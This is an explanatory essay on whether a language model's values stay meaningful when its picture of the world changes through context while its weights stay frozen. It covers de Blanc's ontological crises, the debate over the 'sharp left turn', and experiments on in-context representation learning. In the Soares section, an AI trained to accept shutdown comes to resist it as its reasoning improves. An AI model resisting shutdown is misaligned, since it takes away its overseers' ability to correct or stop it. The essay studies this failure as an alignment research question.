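# World-model change through in-context reasoning and memory when a model's weights are frozen

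## What is an ontological crisis, and what are frozen weights?

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its goal refers to categories that its new picture of the world no longer contains. The idea comes from theoretical work on artificial agents, and Peter de Blanc gave it its standard statement in 2011. The weights of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, are the numbers that training sets in its network. They are frozen when using the model no longer changes them. A model with frozen weights can still come to describe the world differently while it works, through what it reads, works out in writing and keeps in notes. Its values came mostly from training, so they may no longer fit if its description of the world changes and training does not resume.

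The meaning of "world model" is "surprisingly ambiguous", according to Zhu's (2026) *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, which defines it broadly as a learned representation of some part of an environment (its structure, its state, how it changes) that helps a system understand, predict or decide. Such a model can leave out most of reality, as a model of the atmosphere used to forecast the weather does. Language models plausibly have world models. The text they learn from is full of events, actions and consequences, and Zhu points out that learning to predict such text can build an implicit model of the things it describes.

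An ontology is the set of categories a world model uses to describe things, such as "person" or "account". Two models can share an ontology and disagree about the facts, like two maps that both show roads but put one road in different places. They can also agree about the facts but use different ontologies. For example, if one bank database lists accounts and another lists only customers, both can be correct, but the question "which account did she close?" can't be answered from the second.

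Values are harder to pin down. In decision theory, an agent's values are a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible state of the world, and the agent acts to make the expected number high. Nobody writes such a function for a language model. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) uses a definition that suits language models better, in which a value is a normative consideration (one about what is good rather than what is true) that guides how a model arrives at a response. The study inferred 3,307 values, including "patient wellbeing", from the behaviour of Anthropic's Claude models in 308,210 conversations. Values in this sense are patterns in what a model does. They come with no list of the objects they apply to, so it is much harder to see when one has stopped applying.

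### De Blanc's problem

Suppose an agent's first model has a set of states S₀, and its utility function U₀ assigns a number to each of them. The agent then replaces this model with a better one, whose states form a different set S₁. U₀ is undefined for every state in S₁, so the agent has no basis for choosing between plans until someone repairs the function.

One of de Blanc's examples is an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the goal is ultimately about atoms. The agent then acquires a quantum model, in which atoms are no longer sharply defined objects and may not be among the basic objects at all, so the goal depends on something the agent cannot find in its new model.

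An agent that cared only about its sensory inputs would avoid an ontological crisis, because a new theory of the world does not change those inputs. De Blanc rejects this solution because people build agents to change the world, and an input signal is only a stand-in for the changes they want.

He proposes connecting the two models through the agent's actions, which both models share. For example, the old model might be a corridor of four squares, where the agent can step left or right and walls stop it at both ends. Square 4 is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares. It needs a bridge, φ, that gives the probability that each new square corresponds to each old one. With a good bridge, taking a step in the new corridor and then translating to the old one should give the same result as translating first and then taking the step in the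 old corridor.

In this corridor no bridge can manage that exactly. At the right-hand wall another step right changes nothing, and in the old model only square 4 behaves that way, so new square 5 must correspond to old square 4. By the same reasoning new square 1 corresponds to old square 1. Now count steps from the left wall: new square 4 is three steps along, which makes it old square 4. Count from the right wall and new square 4 is one step in, which makes it old square 3. It would have to be both the goal and not the goal. The procedure therefore settles for the bridge with the smallest total mismatch, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The new utility of a state t is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by the bridge:

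U₁(t) = Σₛ φ(s | t) · U₀(s)

If the best bridge matches new square 4 to old square 4 with probability 0.3, and otherwise to squares worth nothing, then new square 4 is worth 0.3.

The function now has a value everywhere, as planning requires, but that value may not be the right one. A designer who wanted the robot at the end of the corridor would assign no value to new square 4, while one who wanted it three steps from the left-hand door would assign all the value there. Both would have written the same U₀, so we can't tell from U₀ which goal was intended. Early readers had similar doubts. In the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one objection was that changing ontologies involves so many hard philosophical problems that the search for specific algorithms "seems doomed or at least highly premature". Another was that the paper did not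 explain the choice of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives a different distance from A to B than from B to A.

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the difficulty arises earlier, because the designer writes the utility function before the agent has learned any model. The function describes objects that the designer expects the model to contain. If nothing in the learned model matches that description, the agent fails or keeps searching for a match.

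How often an ontological crisis is a problem depends on the level of description at which an agent's values are defined. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about, notes that human values do not refer to the lowest level of physics, so people keep them when their knowledge of that level changes radically. People kept the concept of a chair after the discovery of quantum mechanics, for example. De Blanc's temperature agent is in trouble because its goal is defined in terms of atoms, whereas a goal about whether the people in the room are comfortable would have survived the change.

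### How a language model is made and used

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might assign 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To write text, the system picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text.

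Training comes in two main stages. In pre-training the network sees an enormous body of text and has to predict each next token. A loss function scores every prediction, and the loss is large when the model gave the true next token a low probability. Gradient descent then works out, for each weight, which direction of change would reduce the loss, and moves all the weights a small step that way. In symbols, with θ for the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step:

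θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Repeating this over a vast number of examples stores grammar, facts and whatever world model the network has in θ. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good responses and with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or automatic checks approve of. Developers try hardest at this stage to give the model the values they want. Training still works by making small changes to the same weights in response to a score.

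Unlike training, using the finished model does not change its weights. The network takes in text, uses its weights to compute from the first layer to the last (a forward pass), and outputs probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin note that a model may get better at a new task when the prompt contains worked examples, even though only the context and the activations, the temporary values inside the network during the computation, have changed. They call this in-context learning.

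Companies could keep training a model on each user's conversations, but they mostly do not. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes this to the cost and complexity of continual updates, and *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a single set of weights has to serve millions of people with different histories. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), who would like this to change, describe the major platforms as serving requests without ever updating weights for the individual user. This is a drawback for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) point out in *Learning on the Job* that an agent may work through a hard request and then have nothing to build on when the same request comes in the next day. Developers do retrain models after release, so "frozen" weights are fixed only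 between one version and the next.

Between versions, anything new has to reach a model through its context, which is all the text the model can see while it produces its next output. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares the context to working memory. The context holds the developer's instructions, the conversation, the documents and search results that tools return, and, in current models, the reasoning the model wrote earlier in the same task. Anthropic's largest contexts hold a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. A model can also save notes in one session and read them in another, but the notes affect its output only when they are loaded back into the context.

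So there is plenty of room for change, but information in the context can be lost. When a context fills up, many systems replace it with a summary. Dennis and colleagues tested a small open model on the contents of long software conversations. It answered 90.1% of the questions correctly with the full conversation in view, and 43.2% after one round of summary followed by new work.

A model's output can be written as f(θ, c), where θ is the weights and c is the context. When the weights are frozen, only c can vary. But θ already determines how the model will respond to every possible context, including contexts unlike any it was scored on in training.

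### Three grades of change

A context can introduce minor or drastic changes. In a hypothetical example, a clinic runs an assistant with frozen weights and standing instructions to protect patients. The assistant works from the clinic's database, where each patient has a record.

On the first day, a message comes in with the new address of the patient in record 4471, who has moved house. This is a new fact, but the record already has a field for addresses. Letters now go to a different street, and "protect patients" means what it meant before.

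On the second day the assistant reads that another patient died in March. This is a reversed belief, where "belief" means what the model's outputs treat as true. The assistant has to cancel the appointments it booked for her, stop the medication reminders and perhaps ask whether her privacy still needs protecting. That last question is a real one, but it can be stated in the existing categories, since patients are either living or dead and the instruction may cover one group or both.

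On the third day, the assistant receives an audit report in its context. Many of the records are test data left by a software supplier, and some of the others, including record 4471, mistakenly combine the files of two people with the same name. Until now, the assistant had treated each record as one patient. It now needs new categories for test entries, people and files.

Unlike the other two grades, the third involves new information that the old vocabulary cannot express. "The patient in record 4471 is two patients" is a contradiction if a patient is whatever has one record, so the merged files require a new unit of counting. The test data alone are a less clear case, because the old vocabulary can express "many of these patients do not exist," and one could classify that discovery as a large-scale reversal of belief.

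Discovering that one patient record covers two people can also make an assistant's goal unclear. Suppose one of the two people in record 4471 is allergic to penicillin and the other is not. Removing the allergy note would correct one person's file and might kill the other. An assistant that had protected patients by guarding their records can't use that practice to decide what to do. De Blanc's bridge would match both people to the same old patient and give each of them that patient's value, but the old goal didn't specify whether two people in one file count once or twice.

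*The Specification Trap* (2025) describes a case closer to the values that developers train. An AI system learns to value transparency, which at training time means giving clear explanations of its reasoning. Then systems appear that can produce fluent, convincing explanations that are false. The paper argues that the concept of transparency has split, and that this differs from an ordinary shift in the data, which developers can in principle detect and correct by retraining. The argument is conceptual and the paper reports no experiment, but the distinction is the same one that separates the third grade from the other two.

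In the clinic's case, one could reply that the goal was about people all along, much as *Embedded Agency* would lead one to expect. The assistant learned the word "patient" in pre-training, not from this database, and in most of the human writing it learned from, a patient is a person under medical care. On that reading, the audit only corrects a mistake about which rows stand for patients. This may well be right, but it depends on whether the model's behaviour follows the general concept or the rows it has been working with, and the meaning of an English word cannot settle that. The reply also helps less with "transparency", where the general concept itself splits.

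A language model in this position would keep producing output, because a forward pass always returns one, whereas De Blanc's agent cannot plan until it has repaired its utility function. If one of the model's values had lost its meaning, this would therefore show up, if at all, as erratic or oddly confident behaviour.

Some people expect systems that learn their values by gradient descent to avoid this problem, because the same small updates shape both the values and the world model. But in the clinic, the model received no updates between the instruction and the audit. Does a change of the third grade leave the model's values without a clear meaning if it happens while the weights are fixed?

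## Why should learned values keep up with a learned world model?

De Blanc's agent swaps its whole model at once, whereas gradient descent changes a network's values and its world model together, a little at a time. The gradualist argument, which holds that this prevents ontological crises, has three premises:

1. A network's values and beliefs use the same learned concepts.
2. Each update changes the network only slightly.
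3. Every update follows from a score, so feedback corrects values that the network applies wrongly.

If all three premises hold, training refits the values as it changes the concepts, so the values stay connected to the things they are about. Different writers have supplied these premises, mostly while arguing about the wider question of whether an AI system that behaves well will keep behaving well when it becomes much more capable.

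### Support for the premises

Values need no special machinery, argues Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. People love to discuss values, so the text that a network learns from is full of them, and a network that learns to predict this text picks up human values as part of its general model of the world. Millidge's evidence is the reward model, which developers use in post-training to predict how much people will approve of an output. It is often a small addition to the main network, sometimes a single layer that reads the network's internal activations, h, and turns them into a score with a few weights of its own, w:

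r = w · h

Nearly all the recognition of what a text is about happens in h. If further training changes how h represents a patient, the score automatically uses the changed representation, and training can adjust w if the score is wrong.

Quintin Pope, who studies how values form in people and in neural networks, went further in a 2023 interview on AXRP, an AI safety research podcast. He said that people use their values to rank plans, but that their values also affect which plans occur to them. Someone who wonders how to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters rescuing her, but hardly ever of an explosion that throws her body clear, although that would also get her out. If networks are similar, some of their values lie in their predictions, and there is no separate list of valued objects that could go out of date.

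The argument's weak point is the step from understanding values to having them. A network might predict very well what people would call cruel and still not act on that knowledge. Millidge concedes this and admits to not fully understanding how developers instil values in an agent.

Pope (2023) writes in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that training a model to take an action in some circumstance mainly makes similar actions more likely in similar circumstances. The unfinished essay *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* offers a reason based on how gradient descent works. The gradient measures how the loss would respond to each weight if the others stayed fixed, so every change has to be useful by itself. Training therefore can't easily install a new structure that helps only when all its parts are in place. The thesis is that a model's values should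 be predictable from its training data, but the essay ends before the section that was to argue for this.

On AXRP, Pope compared the role of feedback in training models with its role in the human brain, where reward circuitry supervises our thinking throughout life. He welcomed a method that mixes human preferences into pre-training from the start because it brings model training closer to this.

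A toy calculation shows how small steps and feedback work together. Suppose each update moves a value 0.01 away from its proper object, always in the same direction. After 100 updates with no correction, the error is 1. If feedback instead halves the accumulated error after each update, the error settles at 0.01, because (0.01 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.01. Even an error of 1 that arrived in a single jump would shrink below 0.01 after seven halvings, if nothing else went wrong in the meantime. Small steps limit how wrong the values can get before feedback corrects them, but without feedback they only slow the drift.

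In the clinic, this would mean continuing to train the assistant on cases like record 4471, the file that mixes up two people. Deleting the allergy note would get a bad score, and the next update would make the assistant a little more likely to put the people a record describes ahead of the record itself.

### An agent that cannot change its categories

An older reply to de Blanc does not depend on training at all. It holds that an agent of the usual theoretical kind would never abandon its ontology in the first place. Such an agent has a prior, which is a probability for every hypothesis it can consider before it sees any evidence. It then learns by Bayes' rule, where h is a hypothesis and e is the evidence:

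P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e)

Evidence can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero. So if an agent's prior and utility function use the same categories, the agent can't arrive at a theory that its utility function doesn't cover. When the world doesn't fit those categories, the agent either becomes more and more confused or, if its prior is rich enough, finds a way to describe the new facts in the old terms.

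Both outcomes can happen in de Blanc's corridor. Suppose the agent's prior contains only corridors of four squares, in which each step fails with some fixed probability. The real corridor has five squares, so crossing it always takes four steps instead of three. The best available explanation is that a quarter of all steps fail. But on that hypothesis a crossing would take exactly four steps only about 32% of the time (3 × ¼ × (¾)³), and the chance of ten such crossings in a row would be about one in 100,000. The agent still keeps the hypothesis, because its prior contains nothing better, and its observations continue to surprise it.

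If the agent's prior also includes the hypothesis that exactly one step fails on every crossing, that hypothesis predicts every observation perfectly. The agent still believes there are four squares, still values square 4, and takes the far wall to be square 4. That suits the designer who wanted the robot at the end of the corridor but not the other designer, and nothing in the agent's calculations would reveal the problem. The reply avoids the crisis de Blanc describes, because the utility function always has a value, but the goal can still differ from what its designer meant.

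A language model with frozen weights resembles this agent more than it might seem. The probabilities it gives to each next token multiply together into a probability for a whole text:

P_θ(x₁, …, xₙ) = P_θ(x₁) · P_θ(x₂ | x₁) · … · P_θ(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Once training fixes θ, the network assigns a probability to every text that fits in its context. Reading a document amounts to conditioning this fixed distribution on the document, just as the Bayesian agent conditions its prior on evidence.

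The resemblance has limits. A language model's prior comes from a vast amount of text written in many ontologies, including classical and quantum physics, so it is very different from a prior over four-square corridors. The clinic's assistant has probably seen merged medical records in pre-training and could describe record 4471 correctly without any new categories. Its values are not a function over states, so nothing guarantees that they cover everything it can describe. Much of what it conditions on is its own earlier reasoning, which is not outside evidence.

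### The sharp left turn

The dispute about whether values keep up got a name in 2022, when Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* predicted a "sharp left turn". This is a point at which a system's abilities start to work far outside its training conditions but its alignment does not. Alignment here means the system pursues what its developers intended. The slogan for this view is that capabilities generalise further than alignment.

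Soares explains the difference by arguing that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because those lessons have a common logical structure, much as every way of counting apples leads to the same arithmetic. He compares this to a well that systems slide into. Thinking accurately doesn't determine a system's goals, and no comparable well pulls them towards the developers' goals. Learning to think accurately can even undo earlier training. For example, a system trained to accept shutdown will have a reason to resist once it reasons well enough to see that it can't finish anything after being switched off.

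Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares and an early writer on AI risk, makes a similar point about feedback. When a belief is wrong, reality "hits back" by contradicting the belief's predictions wherever the system acts. Nothing similar corrects a value that is right on the cases trainers check and wrong elsewhere. This is a serious objection to the gradualist argument, even while training continues.

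Both men argue from human evolution. Evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how many copies of their genes they pass on) by giving them hunger and sexual desire. When humans became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, they didn't adopt it as a goal, and they invented condoms. According to the forum review *Sharp Left Turn*, Soares is describing a mechanism that would produce a gap between capabilities and alignment, but many readers think he is reporting a gap that has been observed. He has no experiment that shows the mechanism in an AI system. He concedes that most of the advance evidence he expects is already in, so people who doubt him now will probably doubt him until it is too late.

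Pope argues that the evolutionary analogy should carry no weight. An animal learns throughout its life and loses everything when it dies, and evolution then makes one small adjustment to the genes. Pope estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, at two per second. Culture let people pass some of this learning on. He calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. He attributes the sudden human leap to culture preserving learning that used to be lost at death.

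AI training has no such bottleneck, because developers put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result. Pope writes that they would repeat evolution's failure only if they built an inner learner whose objective leaves out human values, gave it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised.

Pope also rejects the idea that modern humans show what happens when a trained system meets a new environment. People learn from birth onwards, so a person raised in the ancestral environment and one raised today are more like two separate training runs. This weakens Soares's main example considerably. But a deployed model with frozen weights did train in one environment and now processes inputs from another, which Pope says is not true of modern humans. If the analogy fails, we have one less reason to expect the deployed model's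 values to break, but no new reason to expect them to hold.

Deployment also brings back a little of the structure that Pope finds missing from training. A model loses what it learned in a session when the session ends, as an animal loses what it learned when it dies, and the next session starts from the same weights. Notes saved between sessions would then play the role of culture. The scale is nowhere near Pope's factor of a billion, and people supervise many of these sessions. But his reassurance was about how developers train models, and this learning happens after training. He was more worried about AI systems that repeatedly refine their own training data, because the long-run effects of such loops are harder to predict than the effect of one step.

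### Learning without a training signal

In his review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes (2025) thinks the real disagreement between the two camps is about autonomous learning, meaning that a system gets better at something by running for longer, with no new training data. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. Autonomous learning requires generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and accumulating them so that later ideas can build on earlier ones.

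Selection can rely on an outside check, as when a chess program plays a game to the end or software verifies a proof. It can also rely on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is coherent, which he likens to an internal loss function. Moral philosophy and business strategy have no perfect outside check, so a system working on them by itself has to use discernment.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy and offers another. A demigod called Ev designs human beings 100,000 years ago. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and some sensible drives, tests them in Africa, and leaves. When she returns, her humans take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and explore video games instead of the landscape. They still have her drives, but learning has created options she never considered. Other writers reply that she ought to be pleased, since humans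 have not died out and still have children. Byrnes answers that there is no fact about whether she would be pleased, because Ev is fictional and several different goals would have led her to the same design. For example, if people replaced their DNA with a sturdier molecule, she might be delighted or horrified. The two designers of the corridor robot left the same kind of question open.

Optimists claim, contrary to Soares, that alignment generalises further than capabilities because judging is easier than doing. Byrnes, for example, is firmly against making a super-plague even though he has no idea how to make one. A system that has learned human preferences can likewise have preferences about things that nobody can do yet. Millidge adds that checking a proof is easier than finding one, that young children know what they want long before they can get it, and that a system unsure whether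 something is good can assume that it is bad. One reader of Byrnes's review argued that goals stated in concepts generalise better than drives tied to sensations, which would make a language model better placed than Ev's humans.

Byrnes thinks the crux is whether a system's motivation survives as its ontology, ideas and options keep changing. He expects "wave after wave of ontological crises" from open-ended autonomous learning. Human supervision would help, because people could clarify what they want after each discovery, but he doubts they will keep doing this at every step once systems can make progress without them. He thinks it might work to engineer a system's motives directly, by attaching them to a concept it has already learned, but this would have to keep working through unlimited learning, and there is no precedent for that. He leans towards pessimism but says he is unsure.

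In January 2025 Byrnes judged that public models did not yet have all three abilities to any significant degree. They could accumulate learning only during training or within a context, and he considered the context far more limited. Agents have become much more capable since then, but with frozen weights they can still accumulate learning only in text.

Text may be enough for a lot, though. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk* argues that gradient descent will rarely build a looping search inside a network, because a transformer, the usual design for language models, uses each weight only once per forward pass. But a long piece of reasoning involves thousands of forward passes, and each takes the text produced by earlier passes as input. This forms a loop outside the network, so gradient descent didn't have to build one inside it.

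### Which premises need the weights to change?

The premise about feedback fails when the weights are frozen, because there are no updates for a score to guide. Weaker kinds of feedback remain, mostly about beliefs. For example, a model may revise what it wrote when a program crashes or a search result contradicts a guess. A user can also object that the model protected the wrong person, and the model may behave better for the rest of the conversation. But the weights that led to the mistake are unchanged, and an agent working alone may have nobody to object. Gradualists can answer that training over long episodes already scores the changes a model makes within a context, so the effects of that training may carry over.

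The premise that changes come in small steps may not hold here. In training, the step size η limits how far one update can move the weights, but nothing similar limits how far one document can move a model's description of the world. The clinic's assistant received the whole audit report at once, and by its next response it no longer treated "one record, one patient" as true. Some researchers think that processing context is equivalent to taking a series of small gradient steps, and if they are right, part of the premise might still hold.

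The premise about shared concepts is the most likely to hold. Freezing the weights doesn't separate values from beliefs, so if the assistant understands the audit through its old concept of a person, its concern for patients may carry over. The reward model's formula, r = w · h, can serve as a simple model of how a network applies its values. In deployment, w stays fixed and the context changes h. If the new h resembles something covered in training, w probably scores it correctly. Otherwise the formula still produces a score, but no one has checked whether scores of that kind are right.

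## Can a model form new concepts from its context alone?

The audit report told the clinic's assistant that some records were test entries and that others mixed up two people. A model can also encounter a new structure that nobody has described to it. For example, an assistant might work through thousands of records that make sense only if some of them mix up two people. It would have to discover this itself, with no weight update to store what it learned. Researchers have studied a much simpler version of this problem, in which the hidden structure is a map and the only evidence for it is a list of words.

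### Words on a hidden grid

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then took a random walk, moving at each step to a word directly above, below, left or right of the last one. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, only the list of visited words, and its task was to continue the list with a word that could come next.

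At each layer, this network represents a word as 4,096 numbers, or a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Park and colleagues averaged the points for each word over the most recent part of the walk and plotted the averages using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points vary most. With little context, the plot had no pattern. With enough context, the 16 points formed the grid, with neighbouring words side by side. In this process, called in-context representation learning, the context changes how the network represents a word while the weights stay the same.

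Words still had their trained meanings in the early layers. In a version of the experiment that put words on a ring instead of a grid, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as we would expect of two fruits. By about layer 26 they were on opposite sides of the ring, where the context had placed them.

The model's predictions improved too. Park and colleagues measured the total probability it gave to the true neighbours of the current word. This total rose slowly as the context grew, then much faster past a certain length. Larger grids needed more context to reach that point.

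### Dirichlet energy

To measure how well the points match the map, Park and colleagues used Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbours:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the point for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the map and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours are close together, but it also falls when all the points move closer together, and it is zero if every word has the same representation. Later studies therefore divide it by the same sum taken over all pairs of words.

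Suppose the words a, b and c lie on a line in that order, so b is a neighbour of both a and c. For simplicity, suppose also that each representation is a single number. Before the model reads the walk, a is at 0, b at 4 and c at 1. The squared distances between neighbours are 16 and 9, which sum to 25. The squared distance between a and c is 1, so the total over all pairs is 26 and the normalised energy is 25/26, or about 0.96. After the walk, a is at 0, b at 1 and c at 2. The squared distances between neighbours now sum to 2, the squared distance between a and c is 4, and the normalised energy is 2/6, or about 0.33. No other arrangement of these three words has a lower normalised energy.

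In Llama the energy reached its minimum shortly before the predictions began to improve quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model finds the structure first and can then make valid predictions. They also tested whether the drawing affects the output by moving the current word's activations along the two main directions to another word's usual position. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the intervention. So the directions have some influence, though Park and colleagues say they are not a full explanation.

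### Words that already have an order

Most concepts that matter to an agent already have learned relations to one another, unlike "sand" and "math" on a random grid. Weekdays are a better test because pre-training has already arranged them in a ring from Monday to Sunday. Park and colleagues put the seven days in a new order around a ring and showed the model pairs of days that were neighbours in that order.

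The old ring still accounted for the two directions in which the activations varied most, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model's predictions followed the calendar at first, but that tendency weakened quickly, and with more examples the model came to predict by the new order. The new structure could therefore control the output while the old one remained the larger feature of the activations.

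The ontological crisis de Blanc describes begins when the old categories disappear from the agent's model, but Llama kept the ordinary week and added a second arrangement. If the same happened to a concept like "patient", a goal stated in the old vocabulary would still have something to refer to. It would be harder to tell which of the two structures the goal followed, and an experiment on seven weekdays in a small model can't show that.

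### Has the model learned a map?

Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a post for the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, that Llama may never have used a map. In this explanation, the model relies on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some heads copy information about the previous token. Others find earlier occurrences of the current token and retrieve whatever came next. Together they form an induction circuit, which predicts "bird" after "apple" if "bird" followed "apple" earlier. On a random walk the retrieved word is always a true neighbour, so this rule gives valid answers without a map.

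Park and colleagues had considered copying as an explanation and rejected it, because a model that only repeated pairs it had already seen would improve along a smoother curve than Llama did. Arditi tested the copying explanation by switching off attention heads. Switching off the 32 strongest retrieving heads lowered Llama's score from about 0.90 to about 0.40, and switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered it to about 0.30. Switching off 32 other heads chosen at random lowered it only to about 0.85.

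The grid in the drawing may be a by-product of the same circuit. Previous-token heads blend each word's representation with that of the word before it, which on a random walk is always a neighbour. In the three-word line, a again starts at 0, b at 4 and c at 1. Adding to each word the average of its neighbours moves a to 0 + 4 = 4, b to 4 + (0 + 1)/2 = 4.5, and c to 1 + 4 = 5. The words are now evenly spaced and in the right order, with the lowest possible normalised energy, although no step involved inferring a line. Arditi applied one round of this blending to 16 random points, and the grid appeared.

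Most tellingly, switching off the retrieving heads made the predictions collapse but left the grid intact in the plot of the activations. A clear map in the activations therefore doesn't prove that the model can use it. Arditi acknowledges that the account doesn't explain why the grid becomes visible only late in the walk, even though previous-token heads work from the first token on.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry*, replied with a harder case. They gave Llama a mixture of passages from two walks, one on a grid and one on a ring, which used the same 16 words. When the mixture contained equal amounts of each, both layouts were visible in the activations, in directions at right angles to each other. They argue that copying would have blended the two. They also transplanted activations from a run that had read only the grid walk into a run that had read the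 ring walk. This shifted the predictions almost completely to the grid, including to neighbours that the second run had never seen together. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first run had seen them together and could have copied them. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the overall structure work side by side.

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) report a result that is harder to explain as literal copying in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*. They built a hidden grid of 16 places and gave each place four words of similar meaning, such as four animals or four foods. The walk moved between places, but Google's Gemma 2 saw only one word from each place it visited. They also kept certain pairs of words out of the walk. For example, if the animals bordered the foods, the walk might never go from one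 particular animal to one particular food. With enough context, the model still gave these missing pairs higher scores than pairs from places that did not touch.

A circuit that only repeats exact pairs could not have done this. But the model already had categories such as "animal" and "food" from pre-training, so it only had to learn from the context how they were connected. This is evidence for a modest form of concept learning, in which a model connects existing concepts in a new way.

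Hosseini and colleagues also found that the way activations change depends on the kind of context. They measured how sharply the path of the activations bends from one token to the next. With longer contexts, the path became straighter in the middle layers for both ordinary prose and the grids, and on the grids this went along with better predictions. In question-and-answer tasks, such as naming a country's capital after a few examples, the path through the answers showed no such trend, and in a set of riddles it became less straight. The researchers did not intervene on the activations, so the straightening may be a side effect and not a cause of the better predictions. Still, a single geometric measure will probably not detect every change that context makes to a model's concepts.

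### A structure the model has but does not use

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, asked whether models could use a structure learned in context for a task other than predicting the next step. They call a representation deployable in a context if it plays a causal role in the model's response there. It is inert in that context if, for instance, researchers can read it off the activations but the model does not use it. It is flexibly deployable if the model can also use it in contexts other than the one that produced it.

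The researchers tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and the open model OLMo 2. The models reliably continued the walk with a valid word when it formed the beginning of their own reply. They did much worse when the same kind of walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in a new reply, even though only an instruction and some formatting tokens lay between the walk and the answer. The activations matched the map about equally well in both conditions.

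In the main test, adaptive world modeling, the model reads a walk and then sees examples of a rule that links positions on the map. The rule might pair each word with the one two squares below it, so if "city" is two squares above "wing", one example would pair "city" with "wing". The model then has to give the partner of a new word. Since the words are arbitrary, the answer depends on where they are on the map.

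The best open models scored about 40% on the four-by-four grid, for both one-step and two-step rules. Simple guessing does nearly as well. For the one-step rule, choosing at random among the words that appeared next to the query in the walk would be right 33.3% of the time (31.2% on a five-by-five grid, and 53.3% and 52.1% on lines of 16 and 25 words). For the two-step rule, a model can guess by elimination. The grid's 16 words form eight separate pairs in which one word is two squares below the other. The six examples use 12 of the words and the query is another, so a random guess among the remaining three would be right one time in three.

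The models might have failed to learn the rule. To check, Lepori and colleagues stated the layout in the prompt by giving each word's coordinates, and kept the rest of the task the same. Scores rose sharply, and some open models exceeded 75% on the smaller grid, so the models could follow the rule when the layout was described in words.

Lepori and colleagues then tested frontier models that reason in writing before they answer: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. Some of these did well when the words were on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When the layout was written out, both Gemini models reached ceiling accuracy.

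The researchers also asked the two Gemini models to describe the structure behind a walk. Most answers mentioned a grid of the right size, which was all the grader required. It did not check the positions of the words. On the rule task, hints about the grid's size and the meaning of the examples helped the frontier models but did not solve the problem. Written reasoning did not reliably help. Gemini Pro usually got worse when it had to reason less, but Flash sometimes improved when it could not reason in writing at all.

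### Newer models and worked examples

Those models date from 2024 and 2025. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) tested the two-step rule again, mostly on newer models, and added up to 32 solved problems to the prompt before the real question. Each solved problem had its own walk, its own examples of the rule and a correct answer. The words were in different places each time, so the model could not copy an answer from one problem to the next.

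All nine models the researchers tested improved. With 32 solved problems, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra was right more than 80% of the time, although the researchers had told it to answer immediately, without written reasoning. Solved problems helped even when their maps had a different shape from the map in the question.

The solved problems did not improve the models' maps. In the open models, the normalised energy hardly changed between no solved problems and 32, and neither did the accuracy with which a simple probe could recover the map from the activations. The solved problems did change where the map lay in the space of activations and how much it mattered. When the researchers erased the map from the activations of three Qwen3 models, the damage relative to erasing random directions was greater with 16 solved problems than with none. This held in all 15 combinations of model and map, and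 the difference was statistically significant in 12. Solved problems seem to teach a model to use a map it has already built.

The models also learned to rule out words that the examples had already used, and Matsutani and colleagues attribute a large part of the improvement to this. They tested this by shuffling the words in the final walk, which destroys the map but keeps the vocabulary. The small Qwen3 models did almost as well as before, so they were mostly eliminating candidates. GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus did clearly worse, so these newer models were using the map.

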